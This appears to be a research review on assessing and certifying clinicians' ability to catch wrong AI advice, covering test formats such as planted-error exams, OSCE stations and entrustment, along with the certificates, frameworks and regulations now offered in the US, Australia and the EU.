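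The errors were of three kinds: wrong answers with explanations that contradicted the evidence, wrong answers with correct explanations, and correct answers with flawed explanations. These probably test different skills, which a single detection rate doesn't distinguish. A trainee may be able to spot a mismatch between a correct explanation and a wrong answer just by reading closely. Someone who accepts a correct answer with a flawed explanation has made no mistake about this patient, but may apply the flawed reasoning to the next one.

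In both studies, the participants' only task was to judge the AI. At work, people are usually trying to treat a patient, and nobody prompts them to check the output. Good results on this kind of test show that someone can find errors when looking for them, which is necessary for safe use but may not be enough.

### Situational judgement tests

In a situational judgement test, candidates read about a difficulty at work and choose or rate possible responses. *A Chinese Expert Consensus on the Artificial Intelligence Proficiency of Medical Students* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends this format for assessing attitudes. Its suggested scenarios include a disagreement between a doctor and an AI, and a patient who questions an AI-assisted diagnosis.

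There is some evidence that such tests predict behaviour, but it does not cover behaviour with AI. The cohort study *Situational judgement testing at different stages of undergraduate medical training* found that scores could predict lapses in professionalism among medical students. How much the scores improved on predictions from academic results depended on when students took the test. Tests with content specific to professionalism and a low cognitive load were the most likely to improve prediction. A test of general good judgement might therefore be a poor guide to safe AI use, and a test about AI would need its own evidence.

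Suppose a test item describes software that reports atrial fibrillation on an electrocardiogram, while the doctor thinks the rhythm is normal. Most candidates will see that checking the tracing or calling a senior colleague is better than starting a blood thinner. But the item has already told them that the doctor disagrees with the software. A doctor with automation bias could get full marks on this item but might accept the software's reading without question if shown the same tracing.

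Omission errors are even harder to include, because an item that mentions a danger the software failed to flag reveals that danger to the candidate.

A situational judgement test can capture what people believe they should do once they disagree with the system. This matters because people who notice a problem don't always act on it, as the pilot experiment with mostly nurses suggested. The test could help a teacher find out whether students think deferring is acceptable or know better and defer anyway. However, a good answer is not evidence that the student would have noticed the problem.

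### Scored chat transcripts

Teachers can also mark a student's conversation with a chatbot. In *A Performance-Based Rubric for Generative AI Use in Medical Students’ Research Tasks*, Shiukashvili and colleagues evaluated 50 submissions by third-year medical students in spring 2025. Each student submitted a structured research proposal, the AI chat transcript and a statement of how they had used AI. The researchers piloted and revised their scoring rubric three times. Three educators then independently scored every submission from 0 to 3 in four domains.

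| Domain | Average score (out of 3) | Agreement, average of three raters | Estimated agreement, one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use documentation | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Prompt generation | 1.33 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Verification | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Integration | 1.64 | 0.83 | 0.62 |

Agreement here is an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly. The published figures describe the average of three people's marks, but most schools would probably have one person mark each transcript. The last column estimates the agreement for a single rater with a standard formula, where R is the published figure:

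Agreement for one rater = R ÷ (3 − 2 × R)

Marks for verification hold up well by this estimate, while those for prompting and integration are much less dependable.

The students did badly on verification, scoring 0 in 60% of submissions and averaging about 1 out of 3 in the rest. The average total score was 4.06 out of 12, but a student with full marks in the other three domains could score 9 without verifying anything. Total scores were not significantly associated with students' grades, although with so few students the study could easily have missed a modest link.

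High agreement between raters shows that different teachers mark the same transcript alike, but not that a student would get the same score on another assignment. Each submission covered only one assignment. Correlations between the domains ranged from −0.21 to 0.31, and the published standard deviations imply an alpha of about 0.27 for the total score. Shiukashvili and colleagues interpret the weak correlations as a sign that the domains are distinct competencies. That may be right, but the correlations could also be weak because one assignment is too little to measure each competency well.

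A more basic limitation of transcripts as evidence of automation bias is that students know a teacher will read them. Students can ask the chatbot for its sources to impress the teacher, or do the messy work in another chat and hand in the cleaner one. The score can also be too low, because a student who checks a claim in a textbook leaves no trace in the chat unless they mention it. Some students who scored zero for verification may therefore have checked.

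Even a complete and honest transcript doesn't show whether a student rightly accepted a paragraph after careful thought or copied it without reading. The students also worked with whatever the chatbot gave them, so a zero for verification doesn't mean that they accepted anything false. Teachers could learn more by giving students AI output with a planted error and checking whether the error appears in the finished proposal. They would still need a baseline from students who worked without AI.

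Colson and Ballard (2026), in *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education*, propose having students write down how they checked an AI response. Students divide the response into claims and decide what evidence each one needs and how much checking it deserves. They compare the claims with the evidence and record a decision on each. In an invented example, an AI states that a 2026 guideline recommends Drug X for all adults with a condition, that the drug is safe in kidney disease at the usual dose, and that this patient should start it today. Students can settle the first claim by reading the guideline, but they need a drug reference to check the dose, and whether to start treatment depends on the patient and a supervisor. Without this exercise, a student who confirms only the guideline might assume that the dose is right too.

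This procedure can show which false claim a student accepted. But the worksheet prompts the checking that people with automation bias tend to skip, so it measures how well students check when asked. It also covers only claims the AI made, so if the AI omits the correct diagnosis, the student has no claim about that diagnosis to examine.

The scheme also handles correct advice rather poorly. Students can decide to use a claim for orientation only, revise it, not rely on it, or escalate it to someone accountable. They can record that evidence directly supports a claim, but they have no option simply to act on it. This caution is reasonable for coaching and feedback, the uses Colson and Ballard intend, but in an examination the rubric could reward students for escalating everything.

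### OSCE stations with faulty AI output

Examiners at an OSCE station can watch a candidate deal with a patient and a faulty AI output at the same time. Gong and colleagues recommend such stations as part of a wider assessment scheme and provide a scoring scale.

Gong and colleagues' consensus lists 21 competencies in knowledge, skills and attitudes, including knowing the limitations of AI, changing an AI's plan when it conflicts with clinical reality, and accepting that physicians bear ultimate responsibility for AI-assisted decisions. Experts rated the importance of each competency from 1 to 5 in two rounds, and all 21 averaged between 4.25 and 4.84, above the required 4.0. To test knowledge, Gong and colleagues recommend a bank of at least 50 questions, mostly with a single right answer. They propose assessing students at the start of medical school, before clinical placements and after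 them.

The paper describes this agreement inconsistently. It gives the number of experts as 32 in some places and 51 in others, while its breakdown by field adds up to 60, perhaps because some people belong to more than one field. The abstract reports eight knowledge competencies, seven for skills and six for attitudes, but the full list has eight, eight and five. The abstract and the main text also name different sets of five priority competencies, with only two in common: keeping the physician in charge of AI-assisted diagnosis, and identifying biases in an AI's diagnoses.

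Yet identifying biases earns the fewest points on the OSCE scale. The last column of the table shows the marks for an imaginary candidate who does everything well except verify the AI's output.

| Dimension | Criterion | Points available | Candidate's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data verification | Identifies source bias or sample limitations in the AI's output data | 20 | 0 |
| Ethical judgement | Correctly cites China's Personal Information Protection Law when handling patient data | 30 | 30 |
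| Communication | Explains the limitations of AI suggestions in plain language | 50 | 50 |
| Total | | 100 | 80 |

If the AI in the station mistakes a heart attack for indigestion, a candidate could accept the diagnosis, handle the patient's data lawfully, explain kindly that AI can be wrong, send the patient home, and still earn 80 points. Another candidate who gets full marks for verification and 60% of the other points would score 68. Because the scale adds all the points together, no pass mark on the total can fail the first candidate and pass the second. Examiners could avoid this by requiring a minimum score for verification.

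Even the 20 points for verification don't quite measure resistance to wrong advice. The published criterion describes observing that the AI probably learned from too few women, which a candidate could do without noticing that its diagnosis is wrong for this patient. A candidate who rejected the diagnosis because of her symptoms, but didn't mention the AI's data, would be safer but might not earn the points.

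The choice of scenario matters too. In one suggested station, an AI misdiagnosis has led to a dispute with a patient. The error is already known, so the station tests how candidates handle the consequences. In another, AI-written notes conflict with the clinical reality. This is a better test of automation bias, provided that candidates have to discover the conflict themselves.

Gong and colleagues report agreement among experts but no trial of the assessment on students, so they have no results on whether two examiners would give similar marks or whether high scorers catch more errors. The consensus is a useful list of things to teach, but the assessment isn't ready to be used to decide who may practise.

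*Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Education* proposes a simulation in which teachers deliberately misconfigure an AI system. Learners have to notice that something is wrong, question the output and correct it. They also have to decide how much human supervision the system needs and explain why. The simulation could include faults other than a single wrong diagnosis, such as software set up for the wrong kind of scan. But learners who know that every session contains a fault will look for one, so the software should work properly in some sessions.

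OSCEs that involve AI may have a different purpose. In *Trustworthy AI-Augmented Objective Structured Clinical Examinations in Nursing Education*, AI plays the patients and helps examiners with scoring and feedback. This puts the examiner, rather than the learner, at risk of automation bias, and according to the paper, too much automation can weaken examiners' calibration.

Stations with faulty advice share a weakness with the mammography experiment. If candidates see the AI's diagnosis as soon as they enter, the examiner can't tell whether those who repeat it gave up a better answer or never had one. Running the same station without AI for comparable candidates would provide a baseline for the group but wouldn't explain any one candidate's mistake.

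### Entrustment decisions

An entrustment decision is a supervisor's judgement about how much supervision a learner needs for a particular activity. Learners start by observing, then work under direct supervision, and eventually work alone. Because supervisors can consider weeks of a learner's ordinary work, they may see habits that the learner would hide or suspend in an examination.

Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* that when a learner uses AI, the supervisor has to judge the learner and the tool separately. A learner improves under supervision and remains accountable for the outcome, but an AI system does not learn from a supervisor's correction and may get worse without warning after an update. If a tool is updated, a supervisor who reasonably let a resident use it alone in March might need to reconsider in April, even though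 the resident's habits haven't changed.

Patil and colleagues propose six levels of entrustment that apply only to AI, mainly to its role in education. Level 0 covers functions that schools should not hand over to AI, such as unreviewed grading. At level 5, AI helps with higher-stakes judgements, such as identifying learners who may need support. Existing competency frameworks still govern judgements about learners. The six levels do not assess whether residents can use AI safely with patients.

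Entrustment has one clear advantage over the other formats because it can reveal omission errors without anyone planting them. A supervisor who examines the patient independently may notice a problem that both the AI and the learner missed.

However, wrong advice may be too rare for a supervisor to see much of it. If 7.8% of consultations involved harmful advice, as in the 2024 review at Penda Health, a supervisor who watched 25 consultations would expect to see about two examples and have a 13% chance of seeing none. The supervisor would also have to recognise the error. If the supervisor and learner read the same AI summary before meeting the patient, they may both miss the same error, and the supervisor will then judge the learner's work to be sound.

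AI-written notes also make it harder to judge a student's reasoning. Patil and colleagues describe clinics where an AI scribe drafts the note during the visit, so a student may never practise turning the patient's story into an assessment and plan. A supervisor who reads a good note may credit the student with reasoning that came from the AI. It would help if the supervisor heard the student's own assessment before either of them opened the note. Patil and colleagues also recommend keeping some assessments free of AI, to check what learners can do unaided, and having learners use AI in others and show how they checked and revised its output.

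### Separate scores for accepting and resisting advice

None of the instruments described here gives separate scores for resisting wrong advice and accepting right advice. The study of trainee general practitioners comes closest, because d′ and response bias together contain much the same information. The Imperial results for individual questions can be separated in a similar way, but the published median combines right and wrong answers.

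Both studies report how groups performed. Each Imperial student saw only five wrong answers, which is too few to grade one student reliably. A student who would catch 71% of such answers in the long run, the group's average, would still catch three or fewer of the five about 45% of the time. Qazi and colleagues also planted errors in their trials to compare groups of doctors, not to grade individuals.

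Pass standards are no better developed. Shiukashvili and colleagues divided the submissions into the lowest quarter, the middle half and the highest quarter. With this method, a quarter of any class will be in the lowest band, whether all the students are safe or none are. Gong and colleagues set no pass mark, and Colson and Ballard leave standard setting to future research. Patil and colleagues conclude that the field lacks agreed instruments for certifying that learners can use AI safely.

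## Certificates, licences and competency frameworks now on offer

None of the American, Australian and European schemes compared here certifies that a clinician can use AI safely, if safe use means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Some have names that suggest they do. An organisation called the American Board of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine awards a certificate, a professional college has advertised a "certification course", and an Australian trade paper reports that people in government are considering an "AI driving license" for doctors.

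Certificates, licences and competency frameworks fall into four categories. A competency framework is a list of what clinicians should know and be able to do, and nobody passes or fails it. A course certificate shows that someone took a course and sometimes that they passed a test on its content. An examination-based credential, such as board certification in an American specialty, requires passing a test to a standard set by an examining body. A condition of practice is a rule that clinicians or their employers have to follow, and it may or may not involve a test. A hospital that sees "certified in AI" on a job application needs to know which of these the applicant has.

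### Competency frameworks

The most prominent American framework comes from the Association of American Medical Colleges, which explains the demand for one on its project page, *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*. The share of US and Canadian medical schools with AI in their curricula rose from 53% in 2023 to 77% in 2024, but there was no common list of what to teach. The association planned to have a volunteer working group draft the competencies, then revise them after focus groups and a modified Delphi process (several rounds of comments on the draft). It aimed to release the final report in fall 2026.

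The AAMC has now published *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*, a framework for developing the skills that medical students, residents and practising doctors need to use AI safely, effectively and responsibly. The series it belongs to is meant to guide curricula, professional development and "formative performance assessment", which gives learners feedback while they are still learning. Certification would need much stronger validity evidence than formative assessment does, even if the framework came with a full set of sample cases.

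*What the AI era doctor should know* (2026), a scoping review, found 54 publications from 22 countries that proposed AI competencies for medical students. It extracted 564 statements and organised them into seven domains, 37 competencies and 170 learning objectives. One domain is the critical appraisal of AI output, and others include law, ethics, research and the theory of AI. Most of the publications were editorials or opinion pieces, so the review is a good list of what people think doctors should learn, but how often a competency appears is not evidence that it protects patients. An examiner couldn't test 170 objectives in any depth and would have to decide which ones matter most for safety.

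Competency frameworks often include critical appraisal without defining it as something an examiner could observe. Patient Safety Learning's *Clinical competency in the age of AI* summarises a white paper that analysed 23 frameworks, including one from England's National Health Service. For frontline staff, the frameworks largely reduced appraising AI recommendations and detecting biased output to "awareness statements". Such a statement might say that a nurse understands that AI can be biased, whereas an examiner could observe whether the nurse questions a biased recommendation for a particular patient.

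The white paper proposes five domains of its own, specified for three career stages and intended to be assessable. Some of the evidence in the summary is weaker than its comparison of frameworks. The summary states that cognitive overload leads clinicians to accept AI uncritically, but supports this with studies in which they overrode, and so rejected, 90 to 96% of alerts. They may well have rejected these alerts without thinking, in which case training them to be more sceptical could make things worse. The summary also presents the Polish colonoscopy results as proof that a skill had atrophied, which the study could not establish.

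Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose three tiers of skill in *From Agents to Governance*, with only the first intended for all clinical staff. They describe behaviour that an examiner could watch. In one tier 1 example, a clinician finds and corrects an invented reference or a wrong dose in a language model's draft by checking it against the patient's laboratory results and trusted guidelines. In another, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by using other software) requests a patient's social history to renew a prescription. The clinician must recognise that the agent doesn't need this information and refuse the request.

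Asking candidates to correct a wrong dose is essentially a planted-error test, so an examiner would also need to include drafts with the right dose and decide how many errors a candidate must catch. Cao and colleagues offer the examples as a starting point for assessments and leave validation to later research.

Their second tier, for smaller groups of expert users, covers the reliability of a whole system. A clinician at this level would notice, for instance, that a model with high overall accuracy often fails for patients who speak a minority language. This tier is useful because the experiment by Vinas and colleagues showed that an error can be invisible in any single case. The third tier is for clinicians who govern AI systems. The paper's example is an informatics director who withdraws the latest version of a discharge-summary tool after its accuracy falls below 95%.

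The American Medical Association (AMA) has concentrated on teaching. In November 2025 it adopted a policy on AI literacy, which Henry (2025) covers in *Boost health AI training across medical education continuum*. The AMA says that under the policy it will write model learning objectives, produce teaching toolkits, expand continuing medical education for practising doctors and lobby for funding. Neither the policy nor a later framework that the AMA wrote with the Digital Medicine Society sets up an examination or a certificate. TechTarget reports in *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* that the framework lists five responsibilities of physicians, including exercising clinical judgement and making sure that AI is implemented safely.

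The association is more demanding of AI systems themselves. *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* (Kallur) describes guidance for AI agents that perform clinical functions, based on the principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Hospitals and practices are supposed to check how well an agent performs and whether it suits their patients before they decide what it may do. The guidance isn't binding. It also concerns evidence about the AI, so a doctor could supervise an agent without ever having shown that they can notice its mistakes.

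In November 2026, the Council of Medical Specialty Societies and the American Academy of Nursing invited applications for a three-year, $10 million programme that is due to end with a national framework for AI readiness. According to the American Academy of Nursing's *Upskill for Health* (2026), at least ten groups will develop AI-related training and new ways of providing care, and some will test their ideas in hospitals and clinics. If these pilots also record how staff respond to correct and incorrect AI advice, the framework could rest on better evidence than the existing ones.

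### Required courses and course certificates

A medical school can go beyond listing competencies by requiring a course. WBUR's *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI* (2025) reported that Stanford University was making AI training mandatory for all its medical students. This should ensure that every student hears about the risks before graduating, but completing a course doesn't show how a student will respond to wrong advice from AI.

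The same broadcast includes an example of careful use. Raja-Elie Abdulnour, an intensive-care doctor in Boston, had a patient on a ventilator who tested positive for streptococcal pneumonia. Normally this would be a reason to switch to a narrower antibiotic, but Abdulnour remembered that the patient had had the same result a few months earlier and wondered whether the test was detecting the old infection. The answer he got from OpenEvidence, an AI tool that searches medical literature, was that the result could be a false positive. He read the whole answer, looked at the references and kept the patient on broad antibiotics. Later tests supported the decision.

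A teacher would hope to see this, but it would be of limited use as an assessment. The AI agreed with a suspicion Abdulnour already had, so the episode doesn't show what would have happened if the AI had confidently and wrongly disagreed.

The American Board of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine (ABAIM), which clinicians and data scientists founded in 2020, offers a certificate to individual professionals. According to Healthcare Innovation's *American Board of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine Provides Training, Certification* (2021), it ran a monthly two-day introductory course for doctors and nurses from around the world. The course covered subjects such as fitting AI into existing systems and reducing algorithmic bias, but not programming. Participants who met a standard of competency could receive a certificate.

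The founders made modest claims for the certificate. Orest Boyko said it showed that people had "learned the basic concepts of AI", and Anthony Chang compared the course to becoming conversational in a language, which seems a reasonable goal for two days. They were planning an intermediate course with workshops on reviewing a paper about AI, designing a project and writing an AI strategy. These skills are useful, particularly for someone who helps a hospital choose software, but none involves deciding whether to follow AI advice about a patient.

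The conference organiser AIMed describes ABAIM's assessment as a certification examination that follows review courses. It gives no sample questions, pass mark or results, so readers can't judge from its description how hard the examination is or whether it includes wrong AI advice.

The word "board" in the name could mislead employers, because in American medicine it usually suggests certification in a specialty. Chang said in 2021 that ABAIM was working towards certification of that kind, and AIMed describes a hope of achieving it "within a few years", on the model of clinical informatics. The introductory course did count as accredited continuing education, and Healthcare Innovation reports that holders used the certificate to look for new jobs and promote change at work. Neither account mentions a regulator or hospital that requires the certificate.

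The certificate's date also matters. Chang told Healthcare Innovation that about 10% of the slides changed every month. If the slides replaced each month were chosen at random, roughly 70% would be new after a year. A doctor who earned the certificate in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, may have learned very little about checking a chatbot's answer.

### What American specialty boards certify

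The American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS) is the umbrella organisation for boards that certify American specialists. These boards can also award a focused practice designation, which recognises additional expertise in one area of a specialty. The American College of Preventive Medicine (ACPM) announced a ten-module "certification course" that appeared to lead to such a designation in AI. The ACPM said the course would help physicians gain the designation through the American Board of Preventive Medicine and the ABMS, and planned to launch it in June 2025.

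That designation did not exist in March 2026. The American Board of Medical Specialties' *ABMS Member Board Focused Practice Designation* (2026) lists all the approved designations, which cover 11 areas, from emergency ultrasound to bariatric surgery. AI is not among them, and the American Board of Preventive Medicine has no designations on the list. A physician could have taken the course to prepare for a future designation.

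The college may have expected an approval that didn't come or is still pending. The designations on the list were first awarded one to four years after approval. If the umbrella board had approved an AI designation in April 2026, a similar timetable would have put the first awards between 2027 and 2030.

This designation also seems unlikely to certify safe use at the bedside. The ACPM says participants would learn to define a problem, decide what data an AI tool needs, work with data scientists and help write policy. These are mostly skills for introducing AI into an organisation.

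The American Board of Preventive Medicine and the American Board of Pathology jointly administer a recognised certificate in clinical informatics, the specialty concerned with information systems in healthcare. According to AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, candidates must already be certified by a member board and then pass a one-day multiple-choice examination. The certificate is much more established than ABAIM's credential, but it is for a specialty, not for every doctor who uses an AI tool.

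AMIA's description of the examination doesn't mention AI, though some questions may well cover it, since AI tools are part of the information systems these specialists manage. Multiple-choice questions could measure automation bias if candidates answered them before and after seeing AI advice, as in the study by Chanda and colleagues. The informatics certificate is good evidence of specialist knowledge, but an employer would have to assume that its holders also resist wrong advice.

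The American Board of Radiology (ABR), which certifies radiologists, has no immediate plans to test this resistance, although radiology would be a natural specialty in which to do so because several of the main experiments with wrong AI advice involved radiologists. The board explains in *A Few FAQs About the ABR and AI* that the use of AI is changing quickly and differs among thousands of hospitals and health systems, so it "cannot reasonably determine a standard level of knowledge and skill". It accepts that it will be responsible for assessing the subject once AI becomes an expected part of effective practice, and it intends to announce the change when it adds AI to its exam blueprints, the published outlines of what each exam covers.

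The board's reason is strongest for questions about particular products, because a resident who had trained with the software used in the examination would have an unfair advantage. It is weaker for a general task, such as reading a mammogram that comes with a wrong suggestion, because Dratsch and colleagues set that task without a commercial product. Yet scores may not carry over from one interface to another, so the board's caution has some basis.

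Most of the American Board of Radiology's AI policy concerns the use of AI to run examinations. The board doesn't allow generative AI to produce exam content, including images, and requires people to make all scoring and certification decisions. *AI Presents Opportunities and Challenges for Medical Specialty Boards* (Kaufman, Canon and Wagner, 2026) describes a review of AI in certification work, for which the board hired an outside consulting firm. The review deliberately excluded changes in clinical practice, such as algorithms that interpret scans independently.

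These policies protect the fairness of an examination, but they have no bearing on whether a radiologist who passes it can recognise an algorithm's mistake. A board that bans AI from its own work could still write a case in which the candidate has to reject wrong AI advice.

### Licences and other conditions of practice

The Medical Republic's *What if you fail your annual AI medical license driving test?* reports that "certain persons in government" in Australia are considering making an AI licence a condition of practice for doctors, which would have more force than a voluntary certificate. The article names no officials and says the idea is at the "thinking it through" stage. The government doesn't appear to have confirmed it, so it is best treated as a rumour.

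Much of the detail is the trade paper's speculation. Doctors might attend a few webinars or lectures and then take an online test, probably every year at first and as part of the 50 hours of professional development they already have to complete. A doctor who failed would not be allowed to use AI in consultations until they passed. Doctors who didn't use AI would not need the licence, though they might have to prove that they weren't using it.

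Two professional development companies supported the idea of a licence in principle. Ramesh Manocha, who runs HealthEd, asked whether the government wanted to address skill, risk or both. The answer would largely determine what the licence meant. The Medical Republic expects a key message to be that doctors must review the AI's output themselves and take responsibility for the decision. A test could easily show that doctors know this rule, but not that they follow it.

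The article also suggests that doctors could take the test as many times as they needed. This would be a serious weakness in a test of automation bias, though it would be sensible if the aim were to make sure that everyone learned some basic facts. In the examination with five planted errors and a pass mark of four, a doctor who catches only half of such errors in the long run has about a 19% chance of passing on one attempt, but a 65% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, assuming new cases each time and no improvement.

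The Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency, the national regulator, published guidance on AI in August 2024. According to the summary in Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*, practitioners must apply human judgement to AI output, understand a tool's training, intended use and limitations, and tell patients when they use AI. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) gives more practical advice on what to do before, during and after using a tool. Neither document requires doctors to be tested on these abilities.

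The Royal Australian College of General Practitioners has added AI to its standards for accrediting general practices, Hoffman reports in *New mandatory criteria for AI use laid out in updated accreditation standards*. A practice that uses AI must have processes for patient consent, for clinical oversight of the output and for monitoring how the tools perform. An accreditor can check for these processes, but a practice that has them may still employ a doctor who too often accepts wrong advice from AI.

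The standards suggest an audit that could reveal such problems, in which practices review what happened after AI recommendations and look for overdiagnosis, misdiagnosis and missed diagnosis. This would reflect real performance more closely than any online test. As at Penda Health, though, harmful advice may be too rare for an audit to reveal much about one doctor, especially in a small practice.

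The Royal Australasian College of Physicians, a separate body for specialists, warned in *Doctors left exposed as AI outpaces legal protections* (2026) that physicians face a significant risk of being held primarily responsible when AI harms a patient. Australian doctors can therefore be liable for missing an AI error even if no one has checked whether they can catch one.

European law puts its general training duty on organisations. Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Commission proposed removing this duty. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), lawmakers weakened it instead, and organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

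AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that employers don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level of competence. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) takes this to mean that they should document their training and awareness programmes but need not certify individuals. A hospital could presumably comply by running suitable courses and keeping records of them, even if some of its doctors still followed wrong advice. The original wording would have given a hospital more reason to check what its staff had learned, although it didn't prescribe an examination either.

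Article 26(2) sets a stricter duty for organisations using AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. They must ensure that the people who oversee these systems have the necessary competence. Both Mondaq articles describe this duty as continuing. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the obligations for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices now start on 2 August 2028. This gives regulators and many hospitals time to decide what evidence of competence they will accept. A performance test would be more informative than an attendance record, which would be the cheapest option.

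In the United States, state medical boards license doctors, so they could require them to pass an AI test to practise. The boards' national federation and the American Medical Association released a joint report in November 2026. *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026), an announcement reposted on NewsBreak by the user cfelixcpa, describes the report as covering priorities for oversight, liability and preparing the workforce. This suggests the boards are still discussing what to do, though an individual state could act first.

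### How the schemes compare

The last column of the table covers only evidence that a score or requirement identifies people who use AI safely. It leaves out evidence that supports other uses, such as certifying informatics specialists.

| Issuer | What it assesses | Format | Must the person catch wrong AI advice? | Published validity evidence for safe AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAMC | Nobody directly; it lists competencies for learners and doctors | Framework for teaching and formative assessment | Not as a condition of any credential | None found |
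| Cao and colleagues | Checking AI drafts and supervising AI agents, among other skills | Proposed simulations and workplace assessments | Yes, in one sample indicator | None yet |
| Stanford University | Not specified | Mandatory training for medical students | Not specified | None found |
| ABAIM | Basic concepts of AI in medicine | Course and certification examination | Not specified | None found |
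| ACPM | Not specified; the course covers planning and introducing AI | Ten-module course | Not specified | None found |
| American Boards of Preventive Medicine and Pathology | Clinical informatics | One-day multiple-choice examination | Not specified | None found |
| American Board of Radiology | Radiology, so far without the clinical use of AI | Certification examinations | No | Not applicable |
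| Australian government (unconfirmed idea) | Probably basic knowledge of AI and its risks | Possibly a yearly online test | Not specified | None; no test exists |
| Royal Australian College of General Practitioners | A practice's processes for using AI | Accreditation of the practice | No | None found |
| European Union, Article 4 | Whether an organisation supports AI literacy | Legal duty on the organisation | No | Not applicable |

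Evidence may exist even where "none found" appears. Examining bodies may keep technical reports private, and a school may have tested its students without publishing the results.

The comparison also has large gaps. It doesn't cover the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps to run the American licensing examination, or British regulators and royal colleges. It also omits hospital accreditors and Asian medical societies, apart from the experts behind the Chinese consensus. Any of these bodies could already have a relevant examination or rule. A journalist at The Medical Republic had the impression that no government outside Australia had introduced an AI licence for doctors, but this was not based on a systematic survey.

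## What an instrument fit for certification would need

Regulators already rely on clinicians to catch AI's mistakes. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output, according to *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026). Under the US Federation of State Medical Boards' 2024 policy, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, a physician who fails to apply human judgment to AI output violates their professional duties, Law360 reports. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) notes that courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty diagnostic software.

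The case for certification starts from the premise that if clinicians have to answer for an AI's mistakes, someone should find out whether they can recognise them. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2026) describes a growing body of research in which physicians are poorly prepared for this burden. But if clinicians can't reliably catch the errors, the same research could also suggest that health systems should stop depending on them to do so, which is closer to what Price and Toro-Tobon have in mind.

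People who want a test disagree about its purpose. BMJ Group's *Overreliance on AI risks eroding new and future doctors' critical thinking* summarises a December 2025 editorial in *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine* that proposes giving learners cases in which some AI answers are correct and others are deliberately flawed. Learners would accept, amend or reject each answer and justify the decision from primary sources. The editorial also recommends supervised assessments without AI and suggests evaluating AI as a separate competency. It is an opinion piece, and it proposes the mixed cases for teaching critical thinking, not for deciding who may practise.

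*Passing is not entrusting* (Nica, Istrate and Povoa, 2026) considers using such cases to certify intensive-care specialists. Hashimoto and colleagues go further and see benefits in certifying clinicians for each AI tool. They argue that surgeons need to know a tool's failure modes and limits, and that a certificate would give patients and hospitals a clear benchmark.

A few hospitals may already set small requirements of their own for using AI. In Virginia Tech Carilion's *The Real Risk*, a faculty member describes a rule that residents must write notes by hand for six months and then pass a review with a mentor before they may use an AI scribe. This rule tests whether residents can write a note, which they need to be able to do to judge one, but not whether they notice the scribe's errors.

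### The steps from an answer to a certificate

The measurement specialist Michael Kane developed a way to lay out what an examiner assumes when using a test score to make a decision. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain it as a chain of four inferences. Applied to AI advice, the chain would look like this:

| Step | What the examiner assumes | Evidence needed |
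|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The mark reflects how the candidate handled the advice | Agreed answers, errors a competent clinician could find, consistent marking |
| Generalisation | The candidate would do about as well on other cases | Enough right and wrong advice, from a wide enough range of cases |
| Extrapolation | The candidate handles advice about as well at work | Scores that predict reliance on AI in routine care |
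| Decision | Acting on the result does more good than harm | A defensible pass mark and better care after certification |

Each step depends on the one before it, so excellent marking can't make up for a lack of evidence about behaviour at work. The amount of evidence needed also depends on the decision. Cook and Hatala use the example of a checklist for lumbar puncture, in which a doctor draws fluid from around the spinal cord. They judge the evidence reasonable for deciding whether a first-year resident may attempt the procedure on a patient under supervision, but insufficient for certifying a neurologist to do it alone.

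The examiner first has to decide what the certificate covers. *The interpretation-use argument* (Raymond, Dai and McAllister, 2024) describes how designers of language tests add a preliminary step to Kane's chain, checking that the tasks represent the activity they care about. "Using AI safely" could mean judging a mark on a scan, questioning a chatbot or noticing that an alert should have appeared and didn't. An examiner could infer little about the third skill from a test of the first.

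### Scoring both kinds of mistake

Nica and colleagues suggest presenting the same clinical problem twice, first without AI and then with an AI recommendation that contains a clinically significant error. Examiners would assess whether candidates identify the relevant information, recognise the error, justify their plan and revise their decision appropriately. The first answer would let examiners distinguish over-reliance on AI from a lack of knowledge. Nica and colleagues say the format still needs testing for validity, reliability, feasibility and fairness.

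If every recommendation in the examination were wrong, though, preparatory courses might teach blanket distrust. The review *Human-GenAI collaboration in clinical reasoning education* reports that warnings about AI's fallibility occasionally led students to give valid suggestions too little weight.

The mixed cases in the BMJ editorial largely solve the problem, provided that examiners score responses to right and wrong advice separately and set a minimum for each. In an examination with 108 pieces of right advice, a candidate who is right 80% of the time unaided would start with about 22 wrong answers that the AI could correct. A candidate who corrected none of them would fail, however well they resisted the AI's wrong advice. However, setting two minimums means that more safe candidates fail by bad luck. If a safe candidate has independent 9% and 10% chances of failing the two parts, the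 chance of failing at least one is about 18%.

The examiner also has to show that the score reflects how candidates handle advice and not just how much medicine they know. Showing that specialists outscore students is popular but weak evidence, because specialists would outscore students on almost any medical test. Cook and Hatala found such comparisons in 306 of 417 studies of simulation-based assessments, and 138 of the 306 reported no other validity evidence. Comparing candidates who did equally well unaided would be more convincing, as would asking some candidates to think aloud and checking that those who rejected wrong advice had noticed the error.

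### How many planted errors a verdict needs

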